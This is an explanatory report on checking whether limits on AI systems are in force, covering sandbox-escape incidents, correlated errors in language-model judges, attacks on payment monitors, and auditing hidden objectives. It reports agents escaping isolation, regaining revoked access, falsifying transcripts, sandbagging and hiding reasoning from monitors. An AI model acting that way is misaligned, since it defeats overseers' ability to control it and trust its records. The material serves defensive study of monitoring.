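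## Control states: whether the limits on an AI system are in force

An inspector can check the simplest limit on an AI system by confirming that a chip is off. Most limits apply while the system is running, and they can fail without changing anything the operator normally looks at. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be cut off from it. Some of these failures went unnoticed for months. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

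### Ordered, reported and actual conditions

People checking a control state can easily confuse three conditions. The *ordered condition* is the setting somebody chose. The *reported condition* is what a log, status message or screen shows. The *actual condition* is whether the limit is working. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the ordered condition, and the staff took it for the actual one.

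The table applies this distinction to five kinds of limit. An AI *agent* is a model that acts, reads the result and acts again in a loop.

| Limit | Ordered condition | Reported condition | Actual condition to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | A rule blocks internet access | The settings page shows "blocked" | No message can get out by any route |
| Filter | Staff switch on a filter for dangerous requests | The filter's status is "active" | Every request goes through the filter, which stops the dangerous ones |
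| Logging | Staff switch on recording | Log files keep arriving | The log shows what the system really did |
| Permissions | Staff revoke an agent's access | The account list no longer includes the agent | The agent has no other way to get the same access |
| Running loop | Staff send a stop command | The run's status is "stopped" | No copy of the agent is still acting |

These conditions can differ for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on an Anthropic document, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

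Limits on training can fail too. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, because this could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several configuration errors caused a fraction of training runs to do so anyway. In April, the company froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those environments for various problems. Automated monitors had flagged some flawed environments before, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

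### The agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, a computing environment separated from other systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

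The agents communicated through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct internet access, but the server could reach the internet to download packages. The isolation therefore depended on agents using the server only for packages. Any monitor that treated traffic to the server as normal would have depended on the same condition.

Staff could have checked in two simple ways whether the agents were actually isolated. They could have left a harmless marker on the server from one sandbox and looked for it from another, to test whether agents were isolated from one another. They could also have compared the server's outside connections with the packages it needed, to test whether the agents were isolated from the internet.

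OpenAI did receive warnings. The dates and responses below come from a technical report by OpenAI:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the messages or their significance |
| June 27 | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | Responders found the messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
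| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Staff took the server offline and closed some routes, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and found a link to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

OpenAI took almost ten weeks from the agents' first message, on May 12, to connect their activity with an attack on another company. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack, on July 16. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on the earlier signals. Another sensor would have added little on June 27, because the responders already knew about the messages.

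The response also shows how hard it is to confirm that permissions and stop commands have taken effect. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 5, but agents had administrator access again by July 13. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the family of models behind the attack was shut down. They later found another version of the model still running with little traffic and shut it down on July 29.

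### Transcripts that show the wrong command

METR investigated the agents' behavior partly by examining about 1,300 *transcripts*, records of each agent's reasoning, commands and results. In at least 96 of them (about 7 percent), an agent made the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

All the falsification METR found was small in scale, and it seemed aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. But METR's automated search missed at least one known case, and more extensive falsification might have been harder to detect.

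OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. OpenAI may have meant changes to existing log entries, since METR found no evidence that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries by July 13. An unaltered log can still mislead if it records the command an agent appeared to give instead of the one the computer ran.

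### Anthropic's unsealed test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were told in the test prompts that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor involved in the tests, they had access without either company knowing.

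Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would have revealed the problem before the first run, and network logs could have revealed it afterward. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

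The statement in the prompt also affected how the models interpreted what they found, and they often treated real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic at first attributed this mainly to the prompt, but later concluded that the models had been biased toward believing they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on one of the incidents, the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning.

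Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still applies if the barrier fails and a description is no longer true.

Anthropic's first review relied partly on the assumption it was meant to check. The company examined 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but its search for such runs missed some. In August it found them, along with a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

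The same contractor had built all four tests. More tests from one contractor can mean more environments that share a mistake, so a verifier should check at least one route out of each environment separately.

### Measuring traffic outside the system's control

The most direct remedy for failed network isolation is to measure outgoing traffic at a point the AI system cannot change. OpenAI is adding network boundaries that its workloads cannot modify, with separate controls around each sandbox and around the wider computer cluster. Anthropic has set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also asks outside testers to allow only the connection to the model unless a test requires internet access. When only one destination is permitted, traffic to any other address is easy to recognize as a problem.

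A meter between OpenAI's agents and the package server would have shown connections to an approved machine. A meter on the other side of the server would have shown the outside destinations, but not necessarily which agent had contacted them. A verifier could compare the two records. For example, if agents request 1,000 packages in an hour and each package needs at most two outside connections, the requests explain at most 2,000 connections. If the server makes 5,000, at least 3,000 were made for some other reason.

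Even an accurate meter on outgoing traffic would have missed the messages between OpenAI's agents, which stayed inside the company's network. It would also miss traffic through a new exit unknown to the verifier. On July 19, agents with administrator access created new connection points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

Traffic alone may also not show that a system has broken a rule. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so outgoing traffic was not in itself a sign of a problem. The verifier would have needed to know which actions the test allowed.

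### Alarms on silence

If a monitor reports only violations, its silence can mean either that no violations occurred or that it has stopped working. A *heartbeat* is a message that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The verifier treats a missing heartbeat as an alarm.

Suppose a monitor sends a heartbeat every minute and 1 percent of them are lost at random. An alarm for every missing heartbeat would produce about 14 false alarms a day. If the verifier waits for three missing heartbeats in a row, false alarms fall to about one every two years, and the verifier still learns of a real failure within about three minutes. Across 10,000 monitors, this rule would produce about 14 false alarms a day. However, losses may not be independent, and one network fault could block heartbeats from thousands of monitors at once.

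A fast alarm can help investigators examine a failure before the evidence disappears. Many of OpenAI's agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, and METR could not determine why. Resets of the agents' computing environments also erased recent transcript history, so METR might have missed a successful attempt to change the records. With an alert at each reset, staff would have known when part of the record was missing, although the alert could not have restored it.

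The main weakness of a heartbeat is that a program may keep sending it after the monitor has stopped checking anything. A better heartbeat includes the number of actions the monitor has examined. A report of no violations is useful evidence if the monitor has examined 12,000 actions, but it is a reason to investigate if the monitor has examined none. The verifier can compare the monitor's count with a separate count of the agent's actions.

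Checking only that a record has arrived and is the usual size can miss changes to its contents. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that found changes in 298 web pages. A check of size alone would have missed 294 of them, because the number of bytes stayed the same.

### Test events

A verifier can also trigger a harmless event to see whether the barrier and the monitor work. For example, a test program inside a sandbox could try to contact a computer that the verifier owns. The result depends on both the attempt and the alarm:

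| Result of the attempt | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Barrier and monitor both work | Barrier works, but monitor does not |
| Gets through | Monitor works, but barrier does not | Neither works |

The test should also cover how people respond to an alarm. On June 27, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm and responders investigated it, but the run continued. The company now expects responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unannounced tests could measure how often they do this.

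Frequent tests shorten the time a failure goes unnoticed. If a barrier fails at a random moment and the next test always detects it, the failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average. This is about 15 days for a monthly test and 12 hours for a daily one. Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. This would catch a connection that was open from the start, but not one that opened later. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a long run also needs checks while it is under way.

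These estimates assume that the test uses the route that has failed. A test of direct internet access alone would have shown that OpenAI's sandbox was closed, even while agents were getting out through the package server. Anthropic therefore recommends that testers also ask the model to look for a way out before the evaluation. It recommends doing this without internet access and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is adding automated tests of its controls and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.

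Like staged violations, test events have to resemble real activity. The verifier should keep the list of scheduled tests where the model cannot read it, and check every alarm against that list so that staff do not mistake a real violation for a test.

### Coverage statements

OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitors, but coverage was poor in the tests where the incidents happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward.

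OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This estimate is weak evidence about future incidents because the company had used this incident to improve the monitors' detection of the same kinds of behavior.

A *coverage statement* reports what share of activity the monitors examine. To estimate how many violations they will catch, the verifier also needs to know where violations are likely to occur:

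share of violations caught = share that occurs in monitored activity × detection rate

Suppose monitors cover 95 percent of activity and catch 90 percent of the violations in it. If violations are spread evenly across all activity, the monitors catch about 86 percent of them. If 80 percent of violations occur in the unmonitored 5 percent of activity, the monitors catch only 18 percent. Violations could easily be concentrated in security tests, because these tests encourage models to look for ways around obstacles and often run without the usual safeguards.

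Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record should state whether the observation finished, what population it covered, and what it left out and why. Protecting a record from tampering does not provide this information. In Anthropic's first review, the reason for leaving out a run would have been that the model was thought to have no internet access. Recording this would have shown that the review relied on the condition it was supposed to check.

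Coverage statements should also specify how much of the monitoring system has been tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes a correction clarifying that the company's simulated attacks tested one key component of its monitoring system, not all of it.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This rule defines which workloads must be monitored, but someone still has to find them all. A count based on the workloads known on July 23 would have missed the version of the model that OpenAI found on July 29.

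An operator could deceive the verifier by leaving workloads out of its coverage statement. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models after training. Fifteen use technology already in commercial service, but Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The verifier needs its own count of the chips and their activity to know whether such an operator's coverage statement is complete.

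## Language models as monitors

Developers often use one language model, called a *judge* or a monitor, to check another, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review millions of transcripts. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues add in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that people find it harder to spot a model's mistakes as models become more capable.

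A *rule engine*, a program that applies fixed rules, is cheaper than either. It can check that the account number on a payment matches the one on file, but it cannot determine whether a message is misleading or whether a piece of code does what the customer asked. A language model can attempt both tasks, but it can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it into giving a wrong answer. Developers who don't trust a single model sometimes use several, which helps only if the models do not all make the same mistakes.

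### What two judges may share

Two judges may have learned the same misconception from overlapping training text. They may also share a *base model*, the general-purpose model that developers train further to make a product, so products with different names can have the same weaknesses. If both judges use the same prompt and it leaves out a rule, neither will enforce that rule.

The documents that judges read can matter even more. Two judges that read the same forged invoice can both understand it perfectly and still approve a fraud. A judge may also accept mistaken reasoning in an explanation written by the system it is checking, as Anthropic's new monitor did.

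### How often models give the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To measure shared mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
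|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to share wrong answers. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get a panel with strongly correlated errors.

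When a language model judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues found a related bias with a measure of similarity that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

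Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of ten-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 81 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

In one study, nine language models judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. When the analysis controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Excluding a judge's own answers from a comparison is therefore not enough to make the judge impartial.

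### Nine judges worth two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information nine judges from seven model families provide as a panel. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones under the effective-number formula. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they were worth 1.99. Working backward from two effective votes gives the correlation:

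9 / (1 + 8ρ) = 2, so ρ = 3.5 / 8 ≈ 0.44

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent ones.

On the sentence task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, although Kohli calculated that independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong, so a verifier could not have treated unanimity as near-certainty.

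Some of these errors came from ambiguous sentences. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human answers, and these panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. The simulated people did not influence one another, so the loss came from some sentences being harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. The nine language model judges lost more, and were worth only 2.67 independent judges even on sentences where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

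Changing the prompt's wording barely affected the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Each of Kohli's tasks had only a few possible answers, so judges that review long reports or code might behave differently.

Later studies also found few effective votes in large panels. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when each answer was counted as right or wrong. But when the study compared the spread of the judges' answers with the spread of people's answers, the same panels were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 people.

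A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its judges. Kohli's panel did about as well as its best judge on one task and worse on the other three, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted the best one. But a verifier can identify the best judge only by testing the judges on cases with known answers.

### When every model is wrong

The average correlation between pairs does not show how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three monitors review 100 violations. Each misses 10, and any two have 5 misses in common. These figures fit two very different situations:

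| Monitors that miss the violation | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 0 | 15 |
| Exactly two | 15 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 5 |

The correlation between any two of the three monitors is 0.44 in both situations, but no violations escape all three in the first, while 5 percent do in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that a system that always returns one of its models' answers must be wrong whenever all of them are wrong, however it chooses between them. Chen studied 67 models from 21 providers. The first version of the study reported that all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, which was more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations.

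That result was overturned in September 2026, when the project's website, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), reported that an audit had found all 17 failures to be evaluation errors. Sixteen came from defective grading, often because the reference answer was in a form that no response could match, and one came from an answer that had been cut off. The corrected count is 0 out of 330, so the true rate for similar problems is probably below 1 percent. The mathematical argument still holds, but the study no longer provides evidence that leading models share many blind spots. The grading errors were themselves a common-mode failure, because one faulty reference answer made all 67 models look wrong at once. Chen could not detect this from the correlations and had to examine the individual questions.

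Even if at least one model is nearly always right, a verifier has to know which one. On 98.4 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and a majority vote on only 84.3 percent. A verifier could instead raise an alarm whenever any model objects, but if 67 monitors each had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about half of all innocent cases would trigger an alarm.

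### An attack on twelve payment monitors

The studies above measured mistakes that nobody was trying to cause. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) examined which monitors fail together under attack. In the experiment, an AI agent proposed to pay a supplier, and several monitors had to decide whether the payment was correct. All the companies and payments were fictional.

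Zanolini used four small models, from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model served as three separate monitors, one for each *evidence source*, which is an independent record that the monitor could check the payment against. The sources were the supplier's invoice e-mail, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's web portal. All 12 monitors also read the agent's note justifying the payment.

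An attacker could forge a source, plant a message in it or write a persuasive justification. Some attacks tried to get a fraud approved, and others tried to block a correct payment. The second kind matters because a system that blocks every payment lets no fraud through but is useless.

Zanolini *pre-registered* the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting any data. The first test, with 2,200 cases, contradicted the original hypothesis, which had treated wrongly approving and wrongly blocking as one kind of failure. Zanolini then pre-registered new hypotheses that separated the two errors, and tested these hypotheses on 6,560 new cases.

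Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved came through a source and fooled only monitors that read it. The design partly explains this, since a forged invoice cannot fool a monitor that never sees it. The failure of persuasion through the justification, which all 12 monitors read, is more informative. No such text got its target monitor to approve more than 8.3 percent of the frauds used to develop it.

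Blocking correct payments was much easier. A typical attack put a false security warning in the justification, and a warning written for one model often worked on others. Zanolini tested 38 of these attacks, each aimed at one or two model families. All 38 made the Ministral monitors reject at least half of the correct payments, and 17 did the same to Qwen. When Zanolini hid the justification from copies of the monitors, no attack fooled any of them that often.

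Two monitors were much more likely to fail together under attack if they read the same source, but sharing a model family made almost no difference. Their shared errors on ordinary payments did not predict their shared errors under attack. This comparison is rough because the monitors made few errors without an attack. Still, a verifier should be cautious about using correlations between monitors' errors on ordinary test questions to predict how they will respond to an adversary.

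### Counting sources instead of votes

A forged invoice can fool all four monitors that read it, so a simple vote among the 12 must require at least five approvals. A persuasive note that turns eight monitors against a correct payment then leaves only four approvals, and the vote blocks it. Zanolini's alternative is to approve a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources:

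| Case | Monitors that approve | At least five votes | At least two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment, no attack | All 12 | Approved | Approved |
| Fraud with a forged invoice | The four that read the invoice | Blocked | Blocked |
| Correct payment with a persuasive note | Four, reading two or more sources | Blocked | Approved |

In the second pre-registered test, the rule that counts sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors that had been more accurate, blocked 7.4 percent, and a simple majority vote blocked 57 percent. The source rule and the weighted vote each approved about 0.1 percent of frauds. Most of the correct payments in this test came with an attack meant to block them, so these figures do not measure how often these rules would fail in everyday use.

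The source rule still lets a fraud through if a forged invoice fools the four monitors that read it and one monitor elsewhere happens to make a mistake. Requiring two approvals from outside any single source removed these errors but blocked 13.2 percent of correct payments.

### The attack that no vote could survive

Zanolini also tested whether any rule could handle the worst attacks. The condition is that no attack on correct payments leaves only monitors that a single forged source could fool.

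The 12 monitors failed this test because of one text written to make Gemma block payments. It led ten of them to block a correct payment, while the other two, which both read the invoice, still approved it. An attacker who forged the invoice could get the same two monitors to approve a fraud. The approvals would be identical in both cases, so any rule that allowed the correct payment would also allow the fraud. Zanolini had specified in advance that this outcome would count against the worst-case claim, and reported it as a negative result.

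The problem went away when Zanolini added a rule engine that compared the payment with the company's own record. Persuasive text does not affect the engine, so under the same attack the payment had approvals based on two sources. With the engine, the condition held for every attack in the study, and the source rule blocked 0.6 percent of correct payments. Zanolini had pre-registered this 13-monitor version as a secondary test.

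A false record can still fool the engine. Zanolini calculates that if an attacker can forge one record and persuade every language model, a system needs three monitors immune to persuasion, each with an independent record. For payments like these, three rule engines could do the monitoring without language models if every source were a structured table. Language models are needed when the evidence is an e-mail or a web page, or when the action requires judgment.

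### Stronger models and the limits of the study

More capable monitors resisted persuasion but not forgery. In tests that were not pre-registered, Zanolini replayed a sample of the attacks on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A forged source fooled each model when it read it, but the planted notes had no effect on Opus or Astra and succeeded only once against Argon. Size alone does not explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, rejected 45 percent of the correct payments targeted by notes in the justification.

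Opus had a different weakness, which Zanolini discovered by accident. A model asked to write an attack refused, and its refusal ended up in the invoice. Opus took the text as a sign of tampering and rejected 11 of 40 correct payments. In a follow-up test, it rejected 30 percent of correct payments when the invoice contained such a line, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none. This caution is reasonable, but an attacker could use it to block payments. A rule that needs only two of three sources would still approve them if only one source looked suspicious.

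The study has one author and has not been replicated. It covers a single invented task, in which every payment has a definite right answer and three separate records to check. The source rule depends on those records being independent. If the supplier's portal and the invoice both take the account number from one database, they count as one source. An attacker who corrupts two independent sources can also defeat the rule.

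The results also apply only to the attacks Zanolini tried. The attacker in the main tests was a small model, and the search for attacks tailored to Opus cost about $76. A better-funded attacker might find text that gets monitors to approve fraud regardless of which source they read. Counting sources would then offer much less protection.

### Grading the independence of an audit

An outside party deciding whether to trust an AI auditor needs some way to judge how independent it is. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three questions. The first is who controls the auditor, and the second is who could have altered the evidence:

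| Grade | Control of the auditor | Reliability of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited team reviews itself | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Logs that the agent cannot alter but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate organization paid by the audited company | Records that nobody can change undetected after they are made |
| 3 | An organization appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable access | Records also protected against fabrication when they are made |

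The third question is how many technical components the auditor shares with the system it audits. An auditor that uses the same model scores 0, while one that is not a trained model, such as a rule engine, can score 3.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose a company hires an outside firm, which earns a 2 for control, and the firm examines records that earn a 3. If the firm's AI auditor runs on the same model as the audited system, the whole audit gets a 0. The firm could raise that grade by using a different auditor, but not by examining better records.

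Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how well an audit works when an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. This audit would reveal only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure assumes that 90 percent of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent, and that the internal team has a 60 percent chance of reporting a fault. Neither value comes from measurements of real audits, so the example shows how the model works but does not estimate how well companies audit themselves.

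The grades also provide little information about how several auditors relate to each other. Three firms with different models and no financial ties could all read the same forged invoice, and it would fool them together, as it did the monitors in Zanolini's experiment.

### Different vendors, similar data

An auditor's model can come from a different company and still share much of its training data with the system it audits. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes shared blind spots to overlapping training text and similar training objectives. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades depend on companies describing their models' origins truthfully, but even an honest company may not know exactly which texts its training data shares with a competitor's.

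There is good evidence that company names are a poor guide to whether models make independent errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public information connecting the two models.

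Ghanem and Al-Bander also treat auditors that share no components as independent in their calculations. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, since such auditors can still miss the same difficult cases. A high grade therefore rules out some causes of joint failure but does not show that joint failures are rare.

A verifier can instead choose judges by measuring their errors. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and searched for better panels by replacing at most two members. The replacements were less accurate individually but made different mistakes. The new panels were slightly more accurate, and their effective size, which measures how varied the judges' errors are, was 25 to 56 percent larger. If the monitor faces an adversary, the test cases should include forged records and attempts at persuasion.

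## Hidden objectives: the available signals and what could defeat them together

A verifier can measure a monitor's errors only on cases where the verifier knows the right answer, and very few such cases exist for the objectives of AI models. A *hidden objective* is a goal or preference that a model has learned but does not disclose. Researchers can be sure that a model has one only if they planted it themselves.

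Compute and control states are easier to define than objectives. Compute is measured in operations, and a researcher can run a calculation that needs a known number of them. A sandbox is open if a message can get out of it. Objectives have no agreed unit, and it can be unclear whether a behavior such as flattering users reflects a goal.

Verifiers have four main signals: the model's behavior in tests, its written reasoning, the activity inside its network, and its training data.

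### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers can test auditing methods by training an objective into a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, four teams with different access to a model searched for its objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how developers score it and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such exercises are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot take part again.

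Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one version subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalized confessions.

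The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the behavior. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
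| Choosing the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Reading results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to generate a wide range of prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat.

The agent's success depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on which tool it used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These figures may also overstate how well the agent would do in practice, because a real auditor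 with ten guesses would not know which one was right.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. In a first phase, limited to 160 person-hours, they classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. In a second phase they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

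### Behavior in tests

A behavioral test puts a model in a situation where an unwanted objective would affect what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that presented extremely difficult security problems alongside a vulnerable server the model was supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the server in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

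The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it simulated security exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as contributing harmful code to somebody else's software project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A model's good behavior on one test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a slightly different situation.

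### Written reasoning

A monitor can read a model's chain of thought for signs of a bad intention, which is most useful when the model's action has an innocent explanation. A model that fails a test on purpose may give the same answers as one that cannot do better, but the plan might appear in its reasoning. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI study in which models wrote statements such as "Let's hack" before exploiting flawed tests. In OpenAI's later evaluations, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only its actions.

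This signal is getting weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model could underperform when asked to without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told models what form their reasoning should take, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one example, it filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk and still answered a trivia question correctly.

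That question needed little reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the steps of a harder problem inside unrelated text, so evasion may work only on tasks that Astra can do without writing out the steps. But Astra can do more without writing than earlier models could. It also writes less, which explains most of the decline, and the gap between the two models narrows when their reasoning is equally long.

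OpenAI has not established why Astra's control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which reuse parts of the network for extra computation that never appears as text. They worried more about other companies taking the technique further than about Astra itself.

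Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor in OpenAI's other tests. However, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is even better at evading such monitors in some tests.

### Activity inside the model

A model's *activations* are the numbers its network computes while processing text. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognize a property, such as deception, from these numbers. In Taylor and colleagues' game, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks and were much more effective than reading transcripts. But the auditors found the probes' scores hard to interpret and check.

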